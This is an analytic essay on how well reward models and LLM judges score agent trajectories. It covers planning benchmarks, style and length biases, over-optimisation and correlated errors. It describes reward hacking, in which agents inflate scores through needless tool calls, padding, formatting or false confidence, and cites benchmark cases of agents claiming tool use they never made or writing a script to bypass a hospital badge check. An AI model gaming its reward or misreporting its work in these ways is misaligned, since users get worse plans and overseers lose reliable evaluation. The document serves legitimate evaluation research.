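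Suppose an agent plans the Lisbon trip with a hotel search and a tool for opening hours. The record soon runs to thousands of tokens, most of them tool output. Some of that output may contradict the agent's text, as when the tool lists a museum as closed on Mondays and the final itinerary puts it on Monday. To catch this error, the reward model has to connect two passages that may be far apart. The traveller may also change her mind halfway through, which can make good early work irrelevant. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, calls such records path-dependent, and they can run to hundreds of steps.

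### Plan-RewardBench

*Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested reward models on this kind of record using Plan-RewardBench, a benchmark of 1,171 pairs of trajectories. Both trajectories in a pair have the same task and tools, and the reward model or LLM judge has to pick the better one. The pairs fall into four families.

| Family | Pairs | What a good trajectory does | Most common fault in rejected trajectories |
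|---|---|---|---|
| Complex planning | 484 | Completes every part of the task with the right tools | Repeating calls for information it already has (53.9%) |
| Error recovery | 361 | Works out why a call failed and changes something | Retrying the same call unchanged (27.2%) |
| Irrelevant or missing tools | 275 | Answers directly, or admits that it lacks the tool | Claiming to have used a tool that it never called (43.7%) |
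| Safety refusal | 51 | Refuses harmful requests promptly, but not harmless ones | Doing what the harmful request asks (44.2%) |

In one safety pair, the agent gives hospital staff a long stretch of harmless technical help. The user then asks for a script to switch off a badge check that is slowing down the tablets. In the better trajectory, the agent refuses and suggests asking for an emergency exception, while in the other it supplies the script.

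Wang and colleagues wanted the worse trajectories to be nearly right. They had agents built on several language models attempt each task repeatedly, and these unaltered attempts make up 70 per cent of the trajectories. They made another 8 per cent by using fixed rules to insert faults, such as a dropped constraint or a budget error. For the remaining 22 per cent, a language model took a high-scoring trajectory and introduced one fault into the text that the user sees, leaving the tool calls and outputs unchanged. They also balanced length and format when choosing pairs, so that a longer or tidier trajectory would not win automatically.

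Language models also supplied the labels. Three judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric for its family, and the median became its score. Trajectories went to a second review if the scores differed by two points or more, if the judges disagreed about a serious fault, or if candidates tied. The researchers discarded cases that were still unclear, then had a judge compare the two trajectories in each pair directly and kept only the pairs where it confirmed the label. They list Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 as the models used for this work.

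Two people then chose the better trajectory in 291 of the pairs. Cohen's kappa between them was 0.71 for planning, 0.75 for error recovery, 0.81 for irrelevant tools and 0.86 for safety. If each person picked the first and second trajectory about equally often, they agreed on roughly 86 to 93 per cent of pairs. These figures don't show how often people agreed with the language models' labels. Both people followed the rubrics and might have chosen differently without them.

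The benchmark is therefore itself partly a proxy for human preference, and it can rate one plan better than another for efficiency alone. In a published planning example, both trajectories solve a series of sums correctly, but one is rated worse because it calculates 5 + 10 + 15 again after already finding the total. A user who saw only the answers would have no reason to prefer either trajectory. A reward model can lose points on planning by overlooking inefficiency, even if it recognises every correct answer.

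### Scores close to 70 per cent, at best

The table gives the percentage of pairs that five scalar reward models and two LLM judges got right. The average covers seven groups of pairs because Wang and colleagues split the planning pairs into four groups, by difficulty and by whether the user sends one request or several.

| Model | Planning, several requests, hard | Error recovery | Safety refusal | Irrelevant tools | Average |
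|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | 65.0 | 69.8 | 58.5 | 66.9 | 69.2 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 66.2 | 67.1 | 54.9 | 62.9 | 67.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Qwen3-8B) | 61.4 | 75.4 | 56.9 | 65.5 | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama-3.1-8B) | 61.4 | 65.1 | 53.9 | 64.9 | 65.9 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 49.1 | 49.3 | 54.9 | 56.9 | 52.8 |
| Qwen-Plus (LLM judge) | 68.8 | 73.8 | 55.9 | 63.7 | 70.0 |
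| GPT-5 (LLM judge) | 45.8 | 69.4 | 84.8 | 69.7 | 68.5 |

Qwen-Plus has the highest average of the models tested, but each average has a standard error of nearly two points, so its lead over the 70-billion-parameter reward model could be due to chance. QRM-Gemma-2-27B is not clearly better than guessing, despite being almost four times the size of InternLM2-7B.

Agreement with chatbot users is a poor guide to these results. The Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 model was 15 points ahead of InternLM2-7B on the Arena votes but is about one point behind it here. What the newer model learned about people's choices between chat answers doesn't seem to have helped it judge trajectories.

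On safety refusals, the six scalar models that Wang and colleagues tested scored between 49.0 and 58.5 per cent. With only 51 pairs, guessing would usually give anything from 36 to 64 per cent, so none of the models clearly did better than guessing. Length may be one reason, because the rejected safety trajectories average 2,233 tokens and the better ones 1,219, so a model that favours long responses would tend to choose wrongly. The LLM judges ranged from 40.7 to 84.8 per cent. Wang and colleagues observed that evaluators often preferred an agent that said it lacked the tools to one that refused on principle, and did not penalise a violation that came after a long run of helpful work.

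Scalar models did much better on error recovery. The Qwen3-based Skywork model got 75.4 per cent of these pairs right, about the same as the best LLM judge (74.9 per cent). Wang and colleagues suggest that scalar models can use explicit signals such as error messages. This is plausible, since recognising a failed call followed by a changed call that succeeds doesn't require a deeper understanding of the plan.

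The results for LLM judges need some caution because the two highest scorers on irrelevant tools, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, are close relatives of the models that supplied the labels and may share some of their preferences. Even so, both scored below 50 per cent on the hard planning tasks with several requests. Stronger general models have also appeared since these tests, so 70 per cent is not necessarily the limit for LLM judges in late 2026.

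Another experiment suggests that Plan-RewardBench measures something useful. An agent made four attempts at each task in the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use, and each evaluator selected one attempt. Random selection gave an overall score of 49.3, and perfect selection would have given 61.5. Qwen-Plus reached 55.1, about half the possible gain, and Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 52.1, about a quarter. A judge that was near chance on Plan-RewardBench barely improved on random selection. Only five evaluators took part, but BFCL's own program scored the attempts, so the language models' labels can't explain the pattern.

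### What happens as trajectories get longer

Accuracy is fairly stable for inputs of up to about 4,000 tokens. It drops sharply above 32,000 tokens, where several evaluators do worse than guessing. The LLM judges lose accuracy faster than the scalar models.

Wang and colleagues think this is because a pairwise judge reads both trajectories together. If each trajectory is 16,000 tokens long, a scalar model reads and scores them separately, 16,000 tokens at a time, while the pairwise judge processes about 32,000 tokens at once. The judge also has to keep track of which tool output belongs to which trajectory, and these are easy to confuse when the trajectories are nearly identical.

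The comparison may favor the scalar models. The longest single trajectory in the benchmark has 29,622 tokens, including the tool descriptions, so an input can exceed 32,000 tokens only if the count includes both trajectories. In that case, no scalar model ever read that much at once. Such pairs are also probably rare, because even the group with the longest trajectories averages only about 6,500 tokens.

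The pattern differs when length is measured in turns instead of tokens. For trajectories with more than 30 turns, the LLM judges averaged 65.8 per cent accuracy and the scalar models 52.0 per cent. The judges were ahead at every length, but by only 3.4 points for trajectories of up to five turns. Both groups were most accurate at 16 to 20 turns, so accuracy does not fall steadily as turns are added. Very short trajectories may look difficult because many of them come from the family with irrelevant tools, where the average is 2.2 turns. A researcher with long trajectories should check a reward model's accuracy at that length, because an average over all lengths could hide near-random accuracy on long ones.

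### Credit for the wrong work

Wang and colleagues describe several recurring mistakes by evaluators, but don't say how often each occurs. Two of them are easy to reproduce with the Lisbon trip.

In the first example, the traveller asks for a hotel near the castle, and the agent finds one within her budget. She then writes that her father is coming and can't manage hills or stairs. Agent A books the castle hotel for two and returns a full itinerary with a correct total. Agent B drops the hotel and searches by the river. Its first search finds nothing, so it widens the area, finds a room and returns a shorter itinerary on level ground.

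B's plan is better because A's would fail as soon as the father left the hotel. But all of A's tool calls succeeded, and its final text agrees with their outputs. An evaluator that rewards completed calls whether or not they still serve the request will choose A. One way to test for this is to delete the message about the father from both inputs and recalculate the margin. If the margin barely changes, the reward model is probably ignoring the change of plan.

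The second mistake, which Wang and colleagues call "effort bias", is to reward needless tool calls. Suppose a traveller says that the museum closes at five, the market closes at seven and the viewpoint is always open, and asks in what order to visit them. The agents' only tools are a hotel search and a currency converter. Agent A uses neither and suggests the museum, then the market, then the viewpoint. Agent B searches for hotels and converts 600 euros into dollars before giving the same answer.

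B's extra calls take time, cost money and add nothing to the plan, but an evaluator that has learned to associate tool use with helpfulness will rate B higher. The reward models in Planorama made a similar mistake: they rated trivia plans with more steps higher, although shorter ones worked better. Removing the two calls and their outputs from B's record would show how much of its score depends on them.

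### Other tests of tool use

Results from two benchmarks built from BFCL seem to conflict on whether scalar models or LLM judges are better at recognising correct tool calls. In *ToolRM*, Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025) paired 1,500 correct calls with incorrect ones, many with small errors such as five players instead of six. Most of the eight general reward models they tested did poorly, while all six LLM judges scored above 80 per cent. In *One Model to Critique Them All*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2025) used 2,983 pairs, including tasks with several turns, and found the reverse. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored 71.2 per cent and Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored 70.2 per cent, compared with 64.2 per cent for the best LLM judge, Claude 4 Sonnet.

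Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Li and colleagues showed each pair to the LLM judges in both orders and counted a judge as correct only if it was right both times. Random guessing would therefore score 25 per cent for a judge, compared with 50 per cent for a scalar model. If a judge's errors in the two orders were independent, a score of 64.2 per cent would mean it was right about 80 per cent of the time in each order (0.8² = 0.64). Plan-RewardBench averages the two orders instead, so its figures for judges and scalar models are easier to compare.

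Li and colleagues also found that multi-turn tasks were harder. The Skywork model scored above 90 per cent on two of the single-turn categories but 59.8 per cent on the multi-turn one. Specialised training improved a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model overall, from 57.6 to 71.9 per cent. The training used pairs of tool calls that a program had labelled by comparing them with known correct calls. *ToolPRMBench* (2026), which tests models that score an agent's individual steps, likewise concludes that larger models do better but that size is not enough without specialised training.

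Some tests use human labels for whole trajectories, but they mostly concern LLM judges. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) had experts label more than 1,300 web-agent trajectories for success, side effects and unnecessary repetition, and tested 12 LLM judges against those labels. It also found that rule-based checks rejected many trajectories that the experts accepted, so such checks are not always a reliable reference either. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) adds 931 human-labelled trajectories from agents that operate phone apps.

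In *ParaAgent* (2026), the LLM judge used for training matched human labels on 89 of 100 trajectories for quality, 83 for faithfulness and 81 for utility. These were reference trajectories, so most were presumably good, and a judge that approved everything might also have scored well. All three studies test whether a judge can recognise good work in a single trajectory. They do not show how often a scalar reward model would choose the trajectory that people prefer.

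## How a score can rise without the plan getting better

An agent can raise its score by making needless tool calls. It can do the same with less effort by making the plan longer, adding headings or using a confident tone, without changing the steps. Developers can unintentionally make this worse by keeping the plans that a reward model scores highest or by training the planner on its scores. Both methods favour good plans, but also plans that the reward model overrates.

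### Style against correctness

Many tests of reward models pair a strong language model's answer with a weaker model's, so a reward model can do well just by recognising the stronger model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) removes this shortcut. It contains correct and incorrect answers to 1,327 prompts in chat, maths, code and safety, and GPT-4o wrote most of the answers. Each answer has a concise version, a detailed plain-text version, and a detailed version with Markdown, the markup that produces headings, lists and bold type. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect one gives nine comparisons per prompt.

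In the easy comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style. In the normal ones the styles match, and in the hard ones the incorrect answer has the more elaborate one. A reward model that ignored style would do about equally well on all three.

| Model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
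| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 85.4 | 70.7 | 45.1 |
| BTRM (Qwen2-7B) | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

The Skywork model's accuracy falls 28 percentage points between the normal comparisons and the hard ones, where the wrong answer is more elaborate, and ends up slightly below chance. On hard maths and code it scored 28.4 and 30.7 per cent, so it chose the wrong answer about 70 per cent of the time. SOLAR, a chat model used as a scorer, tends to score plainer answers higher and is most accurate on the hard comparisons.

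In one published example, a reward model built on Llama-3-8B gave a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat a score of 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66.

Two planners will rarely differ in style as much as some of these answers do. The detailed chat answers are about nine times as long as the concise ones. But the detailed maths answers are little more than twice as long, and the Skywork model's hard accuracy there was even lower than its average. The benchmark can't separate the effect of length from that of formatting, because the more elaborate versions are also longer.

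### Length can also count against an answer

Developers of newer reward models have tried to train away the preference for length, and some have overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems. For each problem, they had a language model write a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words), then pad the correct answer to 477 words. An unbiased reward model should choose the correct answer over the incorrect one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded.

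All five models failed this test. An older one, built on DeBERTa, was at chance on answers of ordinary length but usually scored the padded correct answer above the incorrect one. Several newer models instead scored a concise wrong answer above a long correct one too often. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also found that its baseline reward models gave lower scores to longer maths answers. A researcher therefore can't assume that longer plans will score higher, and has to find out whether each evaluator favours longer or shorter ones.

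Fein and colleagues could reduce the length bias without retraining. They averaged the last token's hidden states over the padded correct answers and over the concise ones, and took the difference between the two averages, rescaled to length 1, as a direction p. They then removed that direction from each hidden state h before the reward head used it:

h′ = h − (p · h)p

This narrowed the gap between padded and concise answers without clearly lowering accuracy. The same method reduced a bias against hedged wording, but it did not work well on preferences for flattery or for the styles of particular language models, which seem to depend on more than one direction in the hidden states.

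### Confident wording

A good plan sometimes has to express uncertainty. "The museum is probably open on Monday, but check before you go" is more useful than a flat statement that turns out to be wrong. To test how reward models score hedging, Fein and colleagues compared answers of the form "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Ideally, a confident correct answer would score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged incorrect one and a confident incorrect one.

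All five models significantly preferred confident incorrect answers to hedged incorrect ones. When the correct answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over an incorrect answer fell by an average of 22.6 per cent. A planner that states every opening time as fact could therefore outscore one that marks the times it couldn't confirm.

Researchers have given less attention to repetition of the prompt's words. Planorama found that trivia plans with more of this repetition tended to score higher, but this was only a correlation, and those plans may also have had other features that raised their scores.

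### Pronouns and stereotypes

The gender of people mentioned in a plan, such as a guide to call or a doctor to consult, can also affect its score. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared 240 pairs of sentences that differ only in whether a pronoun is female or male. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 scored the male version higher in 73 per cent of pairs. Eurus-RM-7B scored the female version higher in 65 per cent and InternLM2-7B in 60 per cent, while ArmoRM and a 70-billion-parameter model from INF Tech showed no clear tendency either way. When the prompt included an explicit instruction to complete the sentence, the Skywork model's figure fell to 61 per cent.

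An average over several kinds of bias can hide all of them. On another dataset, which pairs stereotypical sentences with anti-stereotypical ones, the Skywork model chose the stereotype 51 per cent of the time, which looks neutral. But it chose the stereotype in 64 per cent of the pairs about gender and 58 per cent of those about professions, compared with 43 per cent for race and 40 per cent for religion. (The figure for religion is based on only 78 pairs.) ArmoRM, which had no clear preference between pronouns, chose the stereotype in 67 per cent of the gender pairs, so a model that passes one test for gender bias may not pass another.

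Avoiding stereotypes can also make a model's choices less relevant. InternLM2-7B chose an irrelevant sentence over a relevant but stereotypical one in 56 per cent of pairs, whereas the other four models chose the relevant sentence in 87 to 95 per cent. The irrelevant sentences were shorter on average, but Ghazaryan and Dönmez found the same pattern when the lengths matched.

### Testing a plan scorer by editing plans

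A researcher can test how a reward model responds to presentation by editing one feature of a plan, keeping the content fixed, and scoring both versions. A traveller could follow either version in exactly the same way, so any change in score comes from the edit and not from a better plan. The test has to use the reward model and plans in question, because results from chat and maths don't show how a particular model will score a particular set of plans.

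| Feature | Edit | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add sentences that restate existing steps | No new place, time or price |
| Format | Remove headings, bullets and bold type with a script | The same words in the same order |
| Tone | Change "probably open until six" to "open until six" | The museum really is open until six |
| Prompt's words | Use the traveller's own phrase for each thing she asked for | The same bookings and stops |
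| Pronouns | Change "ask her" to "ask him" | Nothing else has changed |

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) used this design on 300 pairs from *RewardBench 2*. A language model made the preferred responses much longer while keeping their facts, stance and topic, and the test compared the scores of different rewrites. Comparing two rewrites is safer than comparing a rewrite with the original, because rewriting also changes a text's vocabulary and rhythm. If the same language model rewrote both versions, most of these side effects cancel out. Edits that a script can make, such as removing the markup, avoid them.

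The size of a score change means little by itself, because reward models use different scales. In Ghazaryan and Dönmez's test, changing the pronoun moved Eurus-RM-7B's score by about 27 on average across occupations and ArmoRM's by 0.002. Comparing the edit's effect with that of a change that ought to matter is more informative. The researcher can make another version of each Lisbon plan that puts the museum visit on the day the museum is closed, and see which edit moves the score more.

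Suppose that, over 100 plans, adding headings raises the score by 0.4 on average, and moving the museum visit to a day when the museum is closed lowers it by 0.1. A plan with both changes would then outscore the original, workable plan by about 0.3. Headings can also affect a comparison between planners. If 80 per cent of planner A's plans have headings and 10 per cent of planner B's do, headings alone would give A an average lead of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. If A's actual lead is 0.5, more than half of it could come from headings.

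This calculation assumes that headings add the same amount to every plan's score, which is only roughly true. It also requires a record of each plan's features, and simple counts are often enough. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, counts characters, line breaks, exclamation marks and the double asterisks that produce bold type.

### Selecting and training for the score

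So far, nothing has pushed the planner to exploit the reward model's weaknesses. *Over-optimisation* means raising a proxy score, by training or selection, until the quality it stands for stops improving or gets worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of this effect in language models.

Having people judge every stage of such an experiment would cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. This *gold* model scored 100,000 pairs of responses and labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as better. The researchers used 90,000 of the pairs to train *proxy* reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's responses against each proxy and measured how the gold score changed.

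They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved the responses away from the original model's, Gao and colleagues used the *KL divergence*. This compares how likely the new and the original system are to produce each response, and averages the logarithm of the ratio over the new system's responses. For best-of-n it has a simple formula:

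KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

If a planner writes 16 Lisbon plans and keeps the highest-scoring one, the KL divergence is log 16 − 15/16 = 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, which is 1.35 here, and R for the gain in gold score over the original model, the curves that fitted the results were:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

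reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods. Roughly, a describes how fast the gold score rises at first, and b describes how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. For best-of-16, the gain is 1.35a − 1.84b.

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2, best-of-16 raises the gold score by 0.99, and the peak gain of 1.25 comes at about 1,400 plans. If b is 0.4, the peak gain is 0.63 and comes at about 12 plans, so best-of-16 is already slightly past it. The planner's developer would not notice the decline, because the proxy's score keeps rising beyond the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form from results with up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000.

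Part of the rise comes from selecting plans whose scores are too high by chance. If the proxy score is the true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed with the same variance, half of any gain in the score is error. Quality would still rise, but more slowly than the score, so this kind of error doesn't explain a fall in quality. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well after the extra length stops helping.

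### What larger proxies and more data change

Larger proxies reached higher gold scores and suffered less from over-optimisation. Under reinforcement learning, *a* was nearly the same for proxies of every size, so larger proxies did better because their *b* was smaller. But with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

A larger language model gained less from optimisation but did not over-optimise more. Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same change in gold score. A KL divergence of 1.84 nats is therefore informative for best-of-16, but we can't use it to judge whether a planner trained by reinforcement learning is near its peak gold score.

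The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), which train a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of a gold score and found that the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for response length during training did not fix over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

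Gao and colleagues found no equally clean rule for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached with up to 8,192 responses per prompt. This peak grew roughly as √(log M). If the gain were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 comparisons to 360,000 would raise it by only 41 per cent.

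The growth is clearly slow, but its exact form is less certain. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation and log M explained 99.0 per cent. Aouad and colleagues also derive a rule for how much optimisation a proxy can support: the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. Since the KL divergence of best-of-n grows with log n, the number of candidate plans can rise roughly in proportion to the relevant data. Plans make up only a few per cent of a typical preference dataset, so the number of relevant comparisons may be much smaller than the total.

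Both experiments leave out the possibility that a person chooses a plan that only looks as if it will work, because they treat the gold model as right by definition. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their study. It matters a good deal for plans, because people in Planorama were poor at predicting which plan would help them.

### When the evaluation is partly circular

Over-optimisation distorts evaluation when the evaluator resembles the reward model used to optimise the planner. Suppose a developer generates 16 plans for each task, keeps the one that reward model S scores highest, and reports its score under reward model E. If S and E were trained on the same preference pairs, they will overrate some of the same plans. Selecting by S's scores will then raise E's scores partly by favouring better plans and partly by favouring plans that both models overrate.

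An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Let the quality of the plans have a variance of 1. Each model's score is the quality plus an error that also has a variance of 1, and half of the error variance is common to both models. If everything is normally distributed, the best of 16 plans lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected plans improve as follows:

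| Measure | Gain from best-of-16 |
|---|---|
| Score from S, which selected the plans | 2.50 |
| Score from E, which shares half of S's error variance | 1.87 |
| Score from an evaluator with independent errors | 1.25 |
| Actual quality | 1.25 |

Reporting S's own score would double the apparent improvement. A third of the improvement that E shows comes from errors it shares with S, so E is not a fully independent check. These shared errors don't raise the score of a planner that doesn't select its plans, so comparing it with one that does is unfair, even though the same evaluator scores both.

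The planning paper by Zhou and colleagues has this structure. Without knowing what its three evaluators were trained on, readers can't tell how much of the new method's lead comes from shared error.

An evaluator can also favour a planner built on the same base model, even if the two share no preference data. *RewardBench 2* found that reward models have a slight bias towards closely related models. Fein and colleagues report a related effect, in which reward models raise or lower an answer's score depending on how closely its style resembles that of a particular language model.

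### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a *held-out evaluator*, a model that was not used to train the planner or choose its plans and that has a different base model and different preference data. For example, in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation systems on a learned preference model but used a separate language model, PaLM 2 Large, to compare the results. For plans, a researcher could report the gain under the reward model used for selection next to the gain under the held-out evaluator. If the first keeps growing after the second stops, further selection is probably exploiting errors in the reward model. The Llama 2 team feared this when it added its guard reward model.

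Independent evaluators are hard to find because many public reward models share training data. Even reward models trained on separate data may learn the same preference if it is common among annotators, such as a liking for confident answers. An evaluator can also gradually lose its independence as developers use it to choose between versions of a planner. If a developer scores 16 versions and publishes the best one, that version may have scored highest partly because of the evaluator's errors. The effect is smaller than when choosing between single plans, because each version's score is averaged over many tasks.

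For length, the researcher can compare only pairs of plans that are within, say, 10 per cent of each other. This is easy to explain but may discard most of the data. A regression keeps all of it:

margin = m + c · log(length of A's plan / length of B's plan)

Here m estimates the margin between plans of equal length, and c measures how strongly the evaluator's margin changes with length. Both methods can overcorrect, because length sometimes reflects useful content. If A's plans are longer because they include tram numbers, adjusting for length removes credit that A deserves.

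Reducing length's influence on the reward model itself has the same drawback. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites two such methods that weakened the link between length and score but also lowered overall accuracy. On prompts where people favoured the longer response, the failure rate more than doubled. The paper also warns that correcting one bias can shift optimisation pressure to others. A planner that can no longer raise its score by writing more may do so by sounding more certain, so the edit tests are worth repeating after any correction.

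The easiest remedy is disclosure. A report on a planner should name every reward model used to train it, filter its training data or choose its plans. It should also identify those models' preference data, state the number of candidate plans per task, and give the scores without the selection step so that readers can see how much of the planner's lead depends on selection. Developers may not know all of this, however, because a planner built on somebody else's chat model is also influenced by the reward models used to train that model, and its makers may never have published them.

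## What agreement between reward models shows

When three reward models all prefer the same Lisbon plan, the result looks more trustworthy than one model's preference. The argument for using several models has two premises:

1. Each model picks the plan people prefer more often than chance.
2. The models' errors are independent, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the others more likely.

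If each reward model picks the plan people prefer more often than not, and the models' errors are independent, then the models will agree on the preferred plan more often than on the other one, and their agreement should raise our confidence. The second premise is weaker because reward models make *correlated errors*, meaning they are wrong about the same pairs of plans more often than they would be by chance.

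### The arithmetic of three votes

Suppose each of three reward models is right on 65 per cent of pairs, about as often as the better models of 2024 matched the Arena votes. If their errors are independent, all three are right on 0.65³ = 27.5 per cent of pairs, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.65² × 0.35 = 44.4 per cent. The majority is therefore right 71.8 per cent of the time. All three are wrong on only 0.35³ = 4.3 per cent of pairs, so a unanimous verdict is right with probability

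0.275 / (0.275 + 0.043) ≈ 86.5%

Now suppose that on half of the pairs the three models always give the same answer, as if one had judged the pair and the other two had copied it. On the other half they remain independent. Each model is still right 65 per cent of the time, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the change.

| Three models, each 65% accurate | Independent errors | One shared draw on half the pairs |
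|---|---|---|
| Majority verdict is right | 71.8% | 68.4% |
| All three agree | 31.8% of pairs | 65.9% of pairs |
| Unanimous verdict is right | 86.5% | 70.2% |
| 2–1 verdict is right | 65.0% | 65.0% |

Unanimous verdicts become twice as common and much less reliable, so reporting only how often the models agreed would make the second set of models look better than the first. In both sets, a 2–1 verdict is no more reliable than a single model's, because two opposing votes cancel and leave one.

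The first premise can also fail, depending on what the scores are supposed to predict. In Planorama, each of the six reward models picked the plan that helped the agent only about 40 per cent of the time. If three independent models with that accuracy all agreed, they would be right 23 per cent of the time, so their unanimous verdict would be less reliable than a single model's.

### Testing for shared errors

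A researcher who knows how accurate two models are can check whether they agree too often. Suppose both have accuracy p, whichever of the two plans is the better one. With independent errors, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the expected agreement is

p² + (1 − p)²

At p = 0.65 this is 54.5 per cent. In the example with shared draws, any two of the models agree on 77 per cent of pairs. The general formula is

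agreement = 1 − 2p(1 − p)(1 − ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between the two models' errors. An agreement of 77 per cent gives a ρ of about 0.5, which matches the half of the pairs with a shared draw.

If two reward models agree more often than independent models would, but the accuracy of each stays at 65 per cent, their shared verdicts are less reliable. This is because each additional pair on which both are right comes with an additional pair on which both are wrong. Two independent models are right in 78 per cent of the cases where they agree, and the two correlated ones in 69 per cent.

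*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a related measure for questions with several possible answers. The measure is how often two models give the same wrong answer, among cases where at least one of them is wrong. A choice between two plans has only one wrong answer, so the measure becomes the share of these cases where both models are wrong. That share is 21 per cent for the independent models above and 51 per cent for the correlated ones.

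A shared preference for one planner, or differences in difficulty between pairs, can raise agreement above the 54.5 per cent benchmark even if the models' errors are otherwise independent. If both models favour planner A, each might be right on 90 per cent of the pairs where A's plan is better and 40 per cent of those where B's is. With equal numbers of each kind, each model's average accuracy is still 65 per cent, but expected agreement is 67 per cent. If the models are instead right on 80 per cent of easy pairs and 50 per cent of hard ones, again with equal numbers of each, expected agreement is 59 per cent.

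Noisy labels matter more when the reference is human preference. Suppose 73 per cent of people prefer one plan in every pair, and each label is a single person's vote. A model that picks the majority's choice 82.6 per cent of the time will match the label 65 per cent of the time. Two such models, with independent errors about the majority's choice, would agree on 71 per cent of pairs, because when both pick the majority's choice and the voter is in the minority, both seem to be wrong. Agreement of 77 per cent would still be too high for independent errors, but by much less than if the labels had no noise. The test works best with labels that combine several people's judgements.

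### Correlated errors in language models

Most measurements of correlated errors concern language models answering questions or acting as judges, not scalar reward models. These measurements are still relevant because reward models start from the same base models.

The largest study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), compared the wrong answers of 71 language models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 on another. When two models on the smaller leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On the larger leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more on their errors, but so did more accurate models, even when the researchers accounted for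 company and architecture.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) is a closer match for the planning paper. It tests ten LLM judges on preference pairs, using five open base models, including Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with two prompts for each. The average correlation ρ between two judges' errors was 0.21. The same correction that reduces three models' 300 choices to fewer independent ones makes n judges worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, so these ten were worth about 3.5. Correlated errors also reduced the benefit of voting. On 400 pairs, the five judges with the simpler prompt were right 66 per cent of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 70.5 per cent of the time. A majority vote of five independent judges, each right 66 per cent of the time, would have been right 78 per cent of the time.

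Stronger judges were more accurate, but their errors were less independent. Three frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI averaged 92 per cent accuracy on the same pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56, making them equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues found much lower correlations, averaging 0.07, between frontier models and the smaller open ones. Combining the two groups gave more independent evidence, but adding less accurate judges can outweigh that benefit. The majority vote of all eleven judges was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three frontier models alone.

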